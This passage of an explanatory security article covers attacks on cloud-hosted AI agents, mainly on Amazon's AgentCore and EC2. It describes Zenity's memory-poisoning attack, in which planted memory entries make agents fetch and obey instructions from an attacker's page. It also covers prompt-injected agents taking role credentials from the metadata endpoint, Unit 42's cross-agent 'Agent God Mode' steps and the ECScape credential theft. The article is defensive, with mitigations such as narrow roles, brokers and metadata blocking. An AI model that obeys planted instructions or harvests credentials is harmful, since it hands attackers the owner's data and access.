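AgentCore can store an agent's past conversations, and facts drawn from them, for use in later sessions. Zenity's researchers added entries to the long-term memory of other agents. The entries were instructions to open a web address controlled by the attacker before every answer and follow the directions there.

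From then on, the attacker no longer needs the stolen credentials. They expire within hours, but the agent keeps reading the entry, fetching the instructions and acting on them with its own role, which is still valid. Users see only the company's familiar agent, while the attacker can change its instructions at any time by rewriting the web page. The attacker might have the agent pass on users' questions one week and collect new credentials the next.

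The owner therefore cannot end the attack just by cancelling the stolen credentials. Somebody also has to find and delete the false entries, which could be slow if the agent has stored thousands of real ones. Waiting for the false entries to expire is also a poor option. In a toolkit configuration that Unit 42 published, the agent's memory had a retention period of 30 days.

The trick works only if the model treats a stored memory as an instruction, and this version also needs a tool that can open web pages. But an attacker who can write to memory could put the instructions in the entry itself, for example to recommend a particular supplier.

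### What Amazon changed, and when

Zenity reported the two halves of the attack separately, and Amazon dealt with them at very different speeds. Cornelißen gives these dates from Zenity:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that agents can read their credentials from the metadata service |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the broad default role |
| 14 February 2026 | Amazon starts requiring metadata tokens for newly deployed agents |
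| 25 February 2026 | Amazon says it is working on the underlying cause; the role is unchanged |
| 12 April 2026 | Amazon closes the December report as "informative" |
| 22 June 2026 | Zenity checks again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
| 29 September 2026 | Zenity finds the role much narrower |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity publishes |

By 29 September the default role could no longer invoke other agents, read private conversations or open the account's secret store, and Amazon had tightened other permissions too. Zenity doesn't know the exact date of the change. Amazon had received the report about the role at least 161 days earlier, and possibly as many as 260.

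The new default may not help agents that already existed. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* shows that when Amazon's web console creates a default role, it puts the role and its policy in the customer's own account. A change to Amazon's template would probably not change those copies. Anyone who deployed an agent before October 2026 should read the permissions of its current role. Roles made by the console are easy to search for because their names begin with "AmazonBedrockAgentCoreRuntimeDefaultServiceRole".

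### Would the chat message still work?

The attack would probably still work against some agents. Cornelißen describes the first step as harder since February, but not impossible, and how much harder depends on the agent's tools. The token requirement ends the attack on a newly deployed agent that can send only plain GET requests. An agent with a shell, or with a web tool that lets the model set the method and headers, can still get a token, though the extra steps give the model more chances to refuse. Tokens did not stop BeyondTrust in May, but it ran its commands directly, with no model that could refuse them. Agents deployed before 14 February may be no safer than they were, unless their owners have turned off plain requests.

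None of this repeats Zenity's experiment. Zenity's checks in June and September covered the role's permissions, so they don't show whether a current model would follow the longer procedure when a stranger asks. An owner whose public agent has a shell shouldn't rely on the agent to refuse.

### "Agent God Mode"

Like Zenity, Unit 42 found that one AgentCore agent could reach all the others. It described this kind of weakness in April 2026, six months before AgentCorruption, under the name "Agent God Mode". Unit 42 had examined the AgentCore starter toolkit, Amazon's command-line program for putting agents online. A single launch command creates the agent's runtime, its memory, a repository for its container image, and an execution role.

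The role let each agent download any container image in the account, read or change any agent's memory, invoke any other agent, and run code in any code interpreter. All four actions are reasonable when an agent is using its own resources. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* attributes the danger to the wildcard in each rule, an asterisk that stands for every resource of that type.

To alter another agent's memory, an attacker also needed the memory's ID, which is hard to guess. Unit 42 found a way around this:

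1. With a hijacked agent's role, the attacker gets a login for the image repositories.
2. The attacker downloads the target agent's image and looks through its files.
3. One of the files contains the memory ID.
4. The attacker uses the ID to copy or alter the target's conversation history.

Unit 42 downloaded the image and found an ID in it. It based much of the rest on what the policy allowed, and Zenity later did many of these things in practice.

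Permission to run code in any interpreter could take an attacker further still. A code interpreter has a separate role from the agent that calls it. If a company has given one interpreter access to its financial records, a hijacked agent without that access can read them by sending code to that interpreter.

It isn't clear whether Unit 42 and Zenity were looking at the same role. Each described a role that could download images, change memories and invoke other agents. But Unit 42 found its role in the toolkit and emphasized the code interpreters, while Zenity described a default role and listed stored secrets. Either way, Unit 42 reported its findings to Amazon on 17 November 2025, so Amazon knew it was providing roles like this before it heard from Zenity.

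Agents can endanger one another on Google's cloud as well. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers needed only one edit permission to make a rogue agent there, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in its project.

### Who should narrow a default role?

Amazon says customers should limit the roles' permissions themselves. Its security team told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles do not follow the principle of least privilege (giving each program only the permissions it needs) and "should never be used in a production system". Amazon also added a warning to the documentation that the roles are for development and testing. Cornelißen reports that after Zenity published its research, a spokesperson told CSO Online and The Next Web that it showed "expected and documented behavior".

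This argument has some merit. Only the customer knows which of its files an agent needs, and AWS lists access controls and preventing prompt injection among customers' duties. Customers also didn't have to accept the automatic role, since AWS's *Runtime Permissions* explains that they can name an existing one. A very narrow default would also fail on many people's first try, and a beginner who sees a permission error may well respond by allowing everything.

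But the permissions that caused the trouble covered AgentCore's own parts and had little to do with the customer's files. The toolkit had just created the new agent's memory, repository and runtime, so it had the names it needed to limit the role to them. A customer who wanted one agent to call another could have added that permission. Amazon's later cuts to the default role suggest that ordinary agents didn't need such wide access.

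The warning is also a weak safeguard. Amazon added it only after Unit 42's report, and it helps only if people read it. NHI Mgmt Group's *AWS Bedrock agent permissions and the least privilege gap* describes agents that go into production with the permissions they had in testing, which is plausible because an overly broad role never produces an error message.

Each side is right about a different part of the role. Only customers can decide which company data an agent may use. But whoever writes the default is responsible for keeping a new agent out of other agents' conversations, and Amazon was slow to do that. "Expected behavior" is a fair answer to the complaint that code can read its own role's credentials, but a poor answer to the complaint that a public chatbot's role could open other agents' private conversations.

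AWS is now moving customers from the starter toolkit to a newer command-line tool. AWS says the policies this tool creates also grant broad access and are unsuitable for production, so customers still have to narrow them.

### Writing a narrow role

AWS advises starting with no permissions and adding only what each task requires. If the price-comparing company moved its agent to AgentCore, the choices might look like this:

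| What the agent needs | Broad permission | Narrow permission |
|---|---|---|
| Check prices against contracts | Every storage action on every bucket | Read files in the contracts bucket |
| Load its own software | Read every image repository | Read its own repository |
| Remember earlier comparisons | Use every agent's memory | Use its own memory |
| Call a language model | Call any model | Call the one it uses |
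| Call other agents | Invoke any agent | None |

Amazon's own example is broader. In early December 2026, the sample role for container-based agents in AWS's documentation still let an agent read every image repository in its account and region, list all the log groups, and call any language model. Anyone who copies it unchanged keeps two of the permissions that helped in AgentCorruption, those for finding agents and reading their source code. A thief could also run language models at the customer's expense. But the sample doesn't let an agent invoke other agents or read their memories, and the version for agents uploaded as plain code omits access to image repositories.

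Several other AWS features help to keep a role narrow:

- **Permission boundaries.** A boundary is a ceiling on what a role can ever do. If the ceiling covers only the contracts bucket, a colleague who later adds access to payroll changes nothing until somebody raises the ceiling too.
- **Policies drafted from use.** Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer reads the log of what a role has done and drafts a policy that allows only that. The draft will leave out rare jobs, such as a yearly contract review, and it will include anything a hijacked agent did in the meantime, so a person should read it.
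- **Rules on the resource.** An agent's memory, for example, can have its own policy on who may use it, according to AWS. An explicit refusal there overrides any permission in a role. The pay agent's memory could therefore refuse the public agent, even if someone had given the public agent a role that was far too broad.
- **Credentials for one task.** A program can request credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes and carry only part of a role's permissions. For a comparison of office chairs, they might open only the furniture contracts.

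Limiting an agent's credentials to one task helps only if the agent can't also get credentials for the full role. If the agent's own machine holds the full role and the agent is supposed to request narrower credentials, a hijacked agent can skip that step and take the full role's credentials from the metadata endpoint. A separate service, out of the agent's reach, has to hold the full role and issue the narrower credentials.

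AWS advises that an agent's role should have no more access than the people who can call the agent. This is especially strict for a public agent, because its callers are strangers. Its role should permit almost nothing that the owner wouldn't let a stranger do.

### Why open-ended tasks make this hard

The price-comparing agent does one job, so its owner can list what it needs, but many agents have more open-ended work. If an administrator asks an assistant why last month's cloud bill went up, it might look at the invoices, find that one database has grown, read the logs of the program that fills it, and then check who changed that program. Nobody could have listed those steps beforehand, because the model chose each one based on the result of the last. Sonrai Security's *AI in AWS* points out that one prompt can set off a rapid chain of calls to storage, programs and databases.

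If the assistant's role is narrow, it will keep running into permission errors, and its owner will be tempted to add a permission each time. AWS warns against doing this without checking whether the request was legitimate, since nobody removes the permissions later. An error can also mean that a hijacked agent tried something it shouldn't have, and adding the permission would then give the attacker the access they were denied.

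AWS suggests granting unusual permissions only for a single operation, then withdrawing them automatically. This works well if such requests are rare and the person approving them understands what the agent is doing, but if the agent asks forty times a day, people stop reading the requests.

Owners can also divide the work between two agents. The assistant that investigates the bill could have wide permission to read costs and settings but none to change anything or open customers' files. A second agent, preferably one that never reads text from outside, could make the repairs using its own narrow role. An attacker who hijacks the investigator could still learn a lot about the account but couldn't delete the database.

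Even carefully limited permissions can combine to give more access than their owner intended. Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* (2026) reports a test by the security company Skyhawk, whose AI attacker started with low-level access at an unnamed company that had already trimmed its roles. The attacker took over the company's whole AWS organisation by combining permissions that were each legitimate. Skyhawk is describing its own product, but the principle is sound. In Agent God Mode, permission to download an image mattered partly because the image contained the ID of a memory. An owner who reviewed each permission separately would miss that connection, so owners should also check what a thief could do with all the permissions together.

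## Does removing the machine's role remove the risk?

Removing the role stops a hijacked agent from stealing the role's credentials, because the metadata endpoint then has none to return. But other secrets may remain on the machine, and a default setting can give the machine a cloud identity that its owner never chose. If the agent still needs company data, it must have another way to get it, which an attacker who controls the agent can usually use too.

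### No role, or a role with no permissions?

When an EC2 instance has no role, the metadata entries for the role's name and credentials are "not present", according to AWS. An attacker's program can still get a metadata token and request them, but it receives an error. In *AWS Metadata Identity Credentials*, security researcher rhynorater reports finding it "much more difficult" to get further into the account from such machines.

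If an owner attaches a role that permits nothing instead of removing the role, the endpoint still returns working credentials and keeps renewing them.

| | No role | Role with no permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Role credentials on the endpoint | None | A valid set |
| What they open today | Nothing | Only resources whose own policies admit the role |
| What happens if somebody adds a permission to the role | There is no role to change | Every machine with the role gets the permission |

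The last row is the main reason to prefer no role. One role can serve many machines, and AWS says that a change to it reaches all of them. Suppose a company runs 200 agent desktops with the same empty role. If a developer gives that role access to a backup bucket to fix a problem on one desktop, the other 199 get access too.

If the owner removes the role from a running machine's instance profile, the change may not take effect for up to an hour. AWS recommends replacing the profile instead. Neither method cancels credentials that a thief has already copied, so it is cleaner to launch new desktops without a role.

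### What the endpoint still returns

A machine without a role still returns its start-up data, its identity document and, if the owner has allowed it, its tags. Start-up data is the most likely of these to contain a usable secret. Before Amazon introduced roles in 2012, customers sometimes delivered credentials through start-up data, according to *The many ways to obtain credentials in AWS* by the cloud security company Wiz.

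Removing a role can easily lead people back to storing permanent keys on the machine. Suppose the price-comparing company takes the role off its desktop and finds that the start-up script can no longer download the agent's settings from a bucket. A developer fixes this by pasting a permanent access key into the script. The metadata endpoint now returns that key to any program that requests the start-up data, and unlike the role's credentials, the key doesn't expire after six hours. If the company starts twenty desktops with one launch request, all twenty have the same script and key.

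The company would have been safer keeping the role. Tenable's *Ensure IAM instance roles are used for AWS resource access from instances* recommends roles over embedded keys, which are more likely to leak over time. Removing the role helps only if nobody replaces it with a key. The company could build the agent's settings into the desktop's disk image, as long as the image contains no keys.

The identity document is usually harmless, but some systems accept it as a login because Amazon has signed it. If a company's password store gives secrets to any machine that presents a genuine document, a hijacked agent can present one and get those secrets. Owners should check whether anything in the company trusts these documents before calling a desktop credential-free.

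### Amazon's default management role

Detaching a role doesn't remove the instance identity credentials, which let certain AWS services recognise the machine. AWS lists five such services. The concern here is Systems Manager, which companies use to patch and control machines remotely.

When the Default Host Management Configuration feature is on, Systems Manager recognises a machine by its identity credentials and gives it a management role. A desktop that its owner launched without a role can therefore end up with one.

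The owner may not know this, because an administrator turns the feature on for a whole account and region at once. AWS's *Configure instance permissions required for Systems Manager* recommends turning it on where the customer's use case allows. Each piece of advice is sensible on its own, but a company that follows this recommendation can undo its own role-free design.

How much this matters depends on what the management role permits. AWS's *Managing EC2 instances automatically with Default Host Management Configuration* describes the standard permissions as the minimum needed to manage the machines, but administrators can add others. Any addition applies to every managed machine in that account and region. If an administrator gives the role access to a bucket of installation scripts, and one script contains a database password, every agent desktop there can read the password.

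An attacker may not need the metadata endpoint to get these credentials. Wiz explains that Amazon's management program stores its registration key and the resulting credentials in files on the machine. An agent running as an administrator can open those files, but one running as an ordinary user may not be able to.

Attaching a role with no permissions doesn't prevent this. The management program tries the machine's own role first. If that role doesn't let it report to Systems Manager, it uses the default role, and the machine then has the default role as well as the one its owner attached.

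The surest fix is to turn the feature off in every region where agent desktops run. Systems Manager will then stop managing any machine there that relied on the feature, so the company may first have to give its other servers their own roles. Leaving the management program off the desktops is weaker protection, because an attacker's program might be able to register the machine without it.

### Google, Azure and containers

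Google Cloud needs more attention because Compute Engine attaches a default service account to a new machine unless its creator chooses another account or none. In many older projects that account has the Editor role, which lets it change most of the project's resources. Google no longer grants the role automatically in organisations created since May 2024. The machine's access scopes also limit what its tokens can do, unless its creator selects full access. Anyone who wants a credential-free agent desktop on Google Cloud should explicitly choose no service account.

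Azure attaches a managed identity to a machine only if a person or an automatic company policy assigns one. A machine can have several, so removing one may leave others, and the owner should check the full list.

Amazon's container services supply credentials from other local addresses, so a container can have a role even if the machine it runs on has none. Programs also look for keys in environment variables and configuration files. The owner of an agent desktop can be sure it has no cloud credentials only after checking all of these places.

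### Which parts of AgentCore can run without a role?

Of the four components that BeyondTrust tested, only the code interpreter and the custom browser can run without a role. BeyondTrust recommends giving them no role unless the code or the browser needs to call AWS.

This suggests running the agent's own application in Runtime with a very narrow role, and running the code the agent writes in an interpreter with no role. If planted text leads the agent to run a malicious program, the program starts in the interpreter, where there are no role credentials.

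Giving the interpreter no role doesn't protect the Runtime application's credentials if that application also has a shell or a flexible web tool. Zenity's researchers needed only one such tool to collect a Runtime agent's credentials. An owner who sets up an interpreter without a role should therefore make sure that the agent can't run code anywhere else.

### What if the agent needs the cloud to be useful?

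An assistant that repairs cloud systems can't do much without a cloud role, but many agents work entirely through ordinary websites and don't need one. Even when an agent's language model runs in the cloud, the program that calls the model can often run on a separate machine from the agent's desktop and keep its credentials there.

The price-comparing agent uses supplier websites but also needs the contracts. Its owner can remove the role from the desktop and still let the agent read the contracts through a broker, credentials issued for one task, or a separate account.

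All three need to follow the rule in an AWS guide to agent access, which is to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, whatever its owner intended. With a broker, the owner should assume that a hijacked agent will make every request the broker accepts.

### A broker that makes the call

A broker is a program on another machine that holds the cloud role and makes calls for the agent. In the example, it would work like this:

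1. The agent asks the broker for the contract with a named supplier.
2. The broker checks that the supplier is part of today's comparison.
3. The broker reads the contract from the bucket with its own credentials.
4. The agent receives the text of the contract, but no credentials.

A hijacked agent can still ask for today's contracts and send them to the attacker. If the broker doesn't check which suppliers are in the comparison, the agent can ask for every contract in turn. But it can't use the role from another computer, and the requests stop if the owner shuts the desktop down. The broker can also log each request and refuse to release forty contracts in a minute.

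These benefits depend on how much the agent can ask for. If the broker forwards any AWS request the agent composes, the attacker can do everything the role allows, even without the keys. If it fetches any web address the agent supplies, the attacker might be able to use SSRF again, this time to reach the metadata endpoint of the broker's machine, which has a role. A safer broker offers a few fixed actions and checks every value the agent sends. The package-name flaw BeyondTrust reported in the AgentCore software kit shows why those checks need to be strict.

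The desktop also has to prove its identity to the broker. If it uses a stored token, a thief can copy the token, so the broker should accept requests only from the desktop's private network address and only while a task is running.

A broker that keeps a record of earlier requests can apply better rules. *AI Agent Authorization Beyond Authentication* (McDaniel, 2026) describes Amazon's Dogwood as "stateful" authorization for agents, meaning its decisions can take previous actions into account. Such a system might let the agent read contracts but then block it from uploading files. It would still have trouble with a hijacked agent whose requests look exactly like its normal work.

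### Tool servers are not always brokers

Many agents use cloud services through MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent under a standard called the Model Context Protocol. An MCP server can be a broker if it runs on another machine and uses a role that the agent can't reach, but many servers don't meet that condition.

Coding assistants often run MCP servers on the same computer as the agent, with credentials from the developer's own settings. AWS warns that an agent with a shell can bypass the server and call AWS directly. If the server refuses to delete a file, the agent can try to delete it from the command line with the same credentials.

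MCP servers that Amazon hosts don't remove the credentials either. The server runs on Amazon's equipment, but the agent still connects to it with a role that the agent's owner chose. These servers label every call they make, and callers can't fake the label. AWS presents the label as a way to set different rules for an agent and for a developer who makes the same call directly.

For example, the owner could let a developer's role delete files but refuse deletions that arrive through an MCP server. This limits the damage an agent can do by mistake, but it doesn't stop a thief who calls AWS directly, because direct calls carry no label. For a role that only agents use, the owner could instead refuse every call without the label. A thief could still use the stolen credentials, but only for what the MCP server offers.

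### Credentials for one task

Some work involves too many different calls for a broker to handle. For example, an agent may need Amazon's ordinary tools to analyse a large collection of files. The broker can then give the agent temporary credentials for that job only.

Amazon lets a program limit the credentials it requests for a role by attaching a session policy to the request. The credentials then permit only what both the role and the session policy allow.

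Narrowed credentials limit an agent only if it can't also get credentials for the full role. In AWS's sample code, the agent's program uses its execution role to request one-hour, read-only credentials for a second role. An attacker's code in the same microVM can make the same request without the session policy that makes the credentials read-only, and get everything the second role permits.

Even if a broker elsewhere holds the powerful role and sets the limits on each task's credentials, a hijacked agent can copy its credentials to the attacker's computer, where they work until they expire. The agent can also ask for credentials for another task, and if it can invent that task, it can get around most of the limits. The broker should therefore issue credentials only for jobs that a person or a separate scheduling system has started.

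### A separate account for agent machines

A company can also put its agent desktops in an AWS account that contains nothing else of value. If somebody later attaches a role that can read every bucket in that account, the role is less dangerous because the account holds no payroll files or customer database.

A separate account also lets the company turn off the default management role for the agents and leave it on for its ordinary servers, because that setting applies to one account and region at a time.

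A separate account for the agent doesn't completely cut it off from the company's data, because the owner can permit access across accounts. AWS requires permission in both accounts for shared AgentCore agents, so a mistake in the agent account alone doesn't give access to an agent in another account. But if the company has deliberately given the agent account access to the contracts, a hijacked agent with the right role can still read them.

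The designs compare as follows for the price-comparing agent:

| Design | What an attacker can do during the hijack | What continues after the desktop shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Role on the desktop | Use all the role's permissions, from any computer | The same, until the credentials expire |
| Broker that makes the calls | Make any request the broker accepts | Nothing, if the broker accepts requests only from the desktop |
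| Broker that issues task credentials | Use the credentials for each task it can obtain, from any computer | The same, until those credentials expire |
| Role on a desktop in a separate account | Use the role in that account, and on anything other accounts have opened to it | The same, until the credentials expire |

In every case, the attacker keeps any files they have already copied. The broker that makes the calls is the best choice for the contracts, because the agent needs only one simple action. A company can combine the broker with a separate account, which takes little extra work if it already creates its desktops from a template.

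### What AI developers advise

Companies that make computer-use agents give advice that fits these designs, although much of it is general. Since 2024, Anthropic has advised developers in its computer-use documentation to run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, keep account logins away from it, and limit the websites it can reach. A cloud role is a privilege, so minimal privileges on EC2 means giving the instance no role unless the work requires one.

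Anthropic's deployment guide for its agent software kit goes further and recommends a broker, a proxy outside the agent's environment that adds credentials to outgoing requests so that the agent never sees them. OpenAI has also advised developers to run computer-use agents in an isolated browser or virtual machine. Its cloud coding agent, Codex, has made stored secrets available to set-up scripts and removed them before the agent starts work. This works for a password needed only to install software, but not for data that the agent needs throughout its task.

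AWS recommends that agents use MCP servers instead of calling its services directly, partly because the servers make agents' actions easier to monitor. It also advises companies to create roles specifically for agents, because developers otherwise tend to let agents use the developers' own, much broader permissions.

### Amazon's identities for individual agents

Amazon announced a new system for agent identities at its re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, on the system's aim: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions".

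The system gives each agent or other program its own identity, so programs no longer have to share a role. It uses SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, according to the Taiwanese news report *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026). Amazon compares the environment a program runs in with a template and issues a short-lived credential if they match.

| | Position in early December 2026 |
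|---|---|
| Status | Free preview in Amazon's commercial regions |
| Works directly with | AgentCore Runtime, AgentCore Gateway and EKS, Amazon's Kubernetes service |
| Signed tokens (JWT) | Last up to 1 hour |
| Certificates (X.509) | Last 12 hours by default, adjustable from 1 to 12 |

KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* found no general release date in the announcements and no price beyond the preview. The new system is separate from AWS's existing AgentCore Identity service, which manages identities and credentials for agent applications.

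Separate identities should help most where agents share a role. If the retailer's public agent and its pay agent each have their own identity and narrow permissions, an attacker who hijacks the public agent doesn't automatically get the pay agent's access. Investigators can also tell more easily which agent made a call. But as KBY Technologies points out, an agent that runs under a broad role still has all of that role's access, even with its own identity.

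The preview offers less protection against code that a hijacked agent runs. The agent still has to receive a credential, and 林 doesn't describe any check that would distinguish the agent from a program it has just downloaded. A 12-hour certificate would also last twice as long as an EC2 instance role's credentials usually do, so owners who try the preview should consider a shorter lifetime.

The preview does not directly support ordinary EC2 desktops or AgentCore's code interpreter or browser. An owner who wants nothing worth stealing on those machines still has to leave the role off and put any cloud access behind a broker.

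## Can the endpoint be blocked while the agent keeps working?

An owner can usually block the endpoint while the agent keeps working, often losing only some convenience, because few agents need the metadata service for their own work. But a block works against a hijacked agent only if the agent can't change or bypass it. Of the five controls in common use, those furthest from the agent are the hardest for it to change or bypass.

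| Control | Who enforces it | Can a hijacked agent get past it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the service off | The cloud provider | Only with cloud permission to turn it back on |
| Blocking the address outside the agent's sandbox | The host machine, the container network or a metadata proxy | Only by breaking out, or if the sandbox shares the host's network |
| A firewall rule inside the machine | The machine's operating system | Yes, if the agent has administrator rights |
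| A block list in the web-fetching tool | The tool | Yes, if the agent also has a terminal |
| An instruction to the model | The model | Yes |

### Turning the service off

An EC2 owner can turn off the metadata service for a single machine, and AWS says no code on the machine can then use it. This also cuts off the start-up data, the identity document and the instance identity credentials, which removing the role would leave available.

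Some ordinary functions stop working too:

- **Remote login.** A new machine normally gets its owner's public login key from the service. One user of AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, launched a machine with the service off and turned it on again, but still had to restart the machine before logging in.
- **Start-up scripts.** The service supplies them, so AWS warns that they won't run if it is off at launch.
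- **Monitoring and management.** An answer on AWS re:Post says that CloudWatch and Systems Manager will fail.
- **Other software.** Programs may use the service to find out their region, for example, without their owner knowing.

The first two problems arise only if the service is off at launch. An owner can avoid them by letting the machine start normally and turning the service off before the agent begins work. The desktop should have no role even during start-up, because a program could otherwise collect credentials before the service is turned off.

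The metadata service is turned on and off in the cloud account, so a hijacked agent can't turn it back on with administrator rights on the desktop. It might be able to if it has cloud permissions. For example, an assistant that repairs cloud systems could have permission to change metadata settings, including those of its own machine. Owners can forbid such changes in the agent's role or through a service control policy, which sets limits for whole accounts. They can use the same kinds of policy to require that new desktops launch with the service off.

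### Blocking it outside the sandbox

If the host machine needs the metadata service but the agent doesn't, the owner can run the agent in a container or microVM and block its metadata requests from outside that sandbox.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs the agents in its tests with the endpoint blocked. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes Hawk, the system that runs those tests on Kubernetes. Hawk blocks every Kubernetes sandbox from reaching the EC2 metadata address and a second address where Amazon's Kubernetes service gives out credentials, whatever network access a test requests. One type of sandbox is a microVM whose network rules Hawk enforces from outside, so code inside can't loosen them.

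The agents keep working because a trusted program outside the sandbox calls the language model for them. The model's key never enters the sandbox.

On ECS, Amazon's own container service, the method depends on how the containers connect to the network. AWS re:Post gives three cases:

| Network mode | How to block the endpoint |
|---|---|
| Bridge: containers use a virtual network on the host | Add a firewall rule on the host |
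| awsvpc: each group of containers has its own network connection | Turn on a setting in the ECS configuration file |
| Host: containers share the host's network | Not possible |

Sharing the host's network also defeats the hop limit. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* therefore rejects any agent sandbox configured to share the host's network, run as root or have extra system privileges. Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE* lists similar rules for GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service. A developer who copies an unsafe configuration from an old project gets an error, and the sandbox is not created.

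GKE can also replace the endpoint's reply. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes a metadata proxy that runs on every host. When a program in a pod (one or more containers that run together) asks for a token, this happens:

1. The proxy intercepts the request and asks Kubernetes for a signed statement of which workload sent it.
2. The proxy exchanges that statement for a short-lived Google Cloud token in the workload's name.
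3. The program gets a token with the pod's permissions instead of the host's.

This suits an agent that needs some cloud access. A hijacked agent can still steal the pod's token, so the pod's permissions should be narrow too. Pods on the host's network are again an exception, because the proxy doesn't intercept their requests.

A block can also stop working unnoticed. Koyeb's *Escaping GKE gVisor sandboxing using metadata* reports that turning on network policies, a feature for restricting traffic, disabled Google's metadata block for sandboxed pods. Google has since fixed the bug, but it's a good reason to retest a block from inside the sandbox after every network change.

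The test should include a request for a metadata token. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, found that a plain request in an AgentCore code interpreter failed with an "unauthorized" error, but a request for a token succeeded.

### A firewall rule inside the machine

An operating system's firewall can allow or refuse metadata requests based on the user account that sends them. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* gives examples for Linux, BSD and Windows. A rule can refuse one account, or refuse every account except an approved one. AWS suggests that refusing all but an approved account is easier to manage securely, because software added later gets no access unless somebody grants it.

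Suppose a desktop's monitoring program runs under an account called "monitor" and the agent runs under one called "agent". A rule that lets only "monitor" reach the endpoint blocks access from the agent's browser, terminal and downloaded programs, under both IMDSv1 and IMDSv2. The monitoring program still works.

The rule fails if the agent has administrator rights, because the agent can then delete the rule or start a program as "monitor". Many agent desktops grant those rights so that the agent can install software. The default user on a cloud machine can often act as administrator without a password, so an agent running under that account has the rights even if nobody meant to grant them.

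Even with an ordinary account, the block can have gaps. Linux firewall rules disappear when the machine restarts unless the owner makes them permanent. AWS's examples also cover only the IPv4 address, so an owner who has turned on the metadata service's IPv6 address needs a second rule.

AWS's *IMDS credential provider* describes an environment variable that controls whether Amazon's programming libraries try the metadata service. The variable doesn't block the endpoint itself, so it has no effect on a program that contacts the endpoint directly.

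### Block lists and instructions

A web-fetching tool can refuse to open the metadata address. If that tool is the agent's only way to send requests, a good block list is a real defence, because the model can't edit the tool's code. The block list doesn't cover requests the agent sends from a terminal.

The tool should look up the link's numerical address and check that address against the list just before it connects, including after a redirect. Matching the text of the link is unreliable, as Sonrai found with AgentCore's filter. Hawk's outgoing proxy refuses to connect to private or link-local addresses, whatever name the request used. NVIDIA says that OpenShell, its sandboxing software, blocks link-local destinations for the whole sandbox, not just for one tool.

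An instruction to the model, such as "never request instance metadata", is easy to add and can prevent accidents, but it does not block the endpoint. Without it, an agent troubleshooting a failed cloud command might query the endpoint and leave the credentials in its logs. But a prompt-injected model is already following someone else's instructions, and the owner's instruction has no effect on a program that the agent has downloaded.

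### Why outbound filters miss the request

On AWS, a desktop that its owner has restricted to three suppliers' websites can still contact the metadata endpoint. The usual filters act on traffic that crosses the customer's network, and a metadata request never leaves the physical server.

Amazon's documentation lists the metadata service as an exception to four common network tools:

- Security groups, the firewalls that owners attach to machines, do not filter metadata traffic, according to AWS.
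- Network access control lists, which filter traffic for a whole section of a network, can't block it, AWS says.
- Flow logs, which record connections, leave it out, according to AWS.
- Traffic mirroring, which copies traffic for inspection, can't copy it, as AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations* explains.

A company could block all outgoing traffic in a security group and still have a desktop that gives its role's credentials to any program running on it. The network logs would show nothing unusual. Gebala obtained a metadata token in a sandbox where connections to outside websites had failed.

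### What outbound limits can still stop

Limits on outbound traffic can stop a program from sending credentials to the attacker, but not from collecting them. They can also stop the agent from downloading the program, or block the program's connection to Amazon's other services so that it can't use the credentials from the same machine.

Name lookups need a filter of their own. Gebala ran an AgentCore code interpreter in a private network with no route to the internet, and it could still look up google.com. An attacker can hide data in such lookups, as Unit 42 showed. Gebala then added Amazon's DNS firewall with a rule that allowed only Amazon's own names, and the lookup failed. (The lookups that Unit 42 had used in sandbox mode no longer worked in Gebala's test of April 2026, which covered one region.)

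The sites an agent is allowed to visit are harder to deal with. METR warns that its network rules don't stop an agent from sending data to an approved site, for example by uploading it to a public software package library. In a strict sandbox that uses Hawk's proxy, approved sites normally accept only requests that read data, so an agent can copy code from GitHub but can't upload any. Even then, a program can send out stolen data by including it in the web address it requests.

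This is a particular problem for the price-comparing agent, because the attacker may have planted the instructions on an approved supplier's site. An attacker who controls the whole site can receive the credentials at an approved destination.

### ECScape: containers that share a host

Blocking the endpoint matters more when containers with different permissions share a machine. ECS lets an owner give each task (a group of containers that do one job) its own role, but *ECScape* (Haziz, 2025), presented at the Black Hat security conference, showed that a task could get the credentials of other tasks on the same EC2 machine.

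The attack began with the metadata endpoint, which containers could reach by default. Without breaking out of its container, the attacking code used the endpoint to get the host's role credentials, then posed as the Amazon program that manages containers on that machine. Amazon sends that program the credentials for every task there, so the attacking code received them too.

In Haziz's demonstration, the attacking task had a role that forbade every action. The task used one neighbouring task's role to delete a storage bucket and another's to read a database secret. Amazon's activity log would record such actions under the neighbouring task's role.

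Amazon told Haziz that ECS was working as designed, and it issued no vulnerability notice. In a statement Haziz reproduced in *Expanding Privileges in the Cloud*, Amazon said that "containers were and are never considered a security boundary in AWS". It was considering changing the default that lets containers reach the host's credentials, but said the change would complicate such an attack but not prevent it.

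Amazon revised *Security considerations for running containers on Amazon ECS* twice in the summer of 2025 to clarify where the boundaries are. AWS also warns that containers may be able to read credentials and temporary files from other tasks on the same EC2 machine, including files left by tasks that have finished. For stronger separation, it points customers to Fargate, a version of the service in which tasks don't share a machine. Haziz says that ECScape doesn't affect Fargate.

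Amazon is right that a container is a weak barrier, but an owner who gives each task its own role will naturally expect the roles to stay separate, and Amazon's default settings allowed the first step of the attack. Haziz calls blocking the endpoint the most effective single precaution. He suggests a security group as one way to do this, but that won't work, according to Amazon's documentation, so owners should use the ECS setting or a firewall rule on the host.

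Since Amazon doesn't guarantee that even this will work, tasks with very different permissions should run on different machines. The retailer's public agent and its pay agent shouldn't share a host, and a broker that holds a cloud role shouldn't run in a container on the same host as the agent it protects against.

### An arrangement for the price-comparing agent

The company already has a good design for the contracts, which is a desktop with no role and a broker that fetches one contract at a time. It can add these controls:

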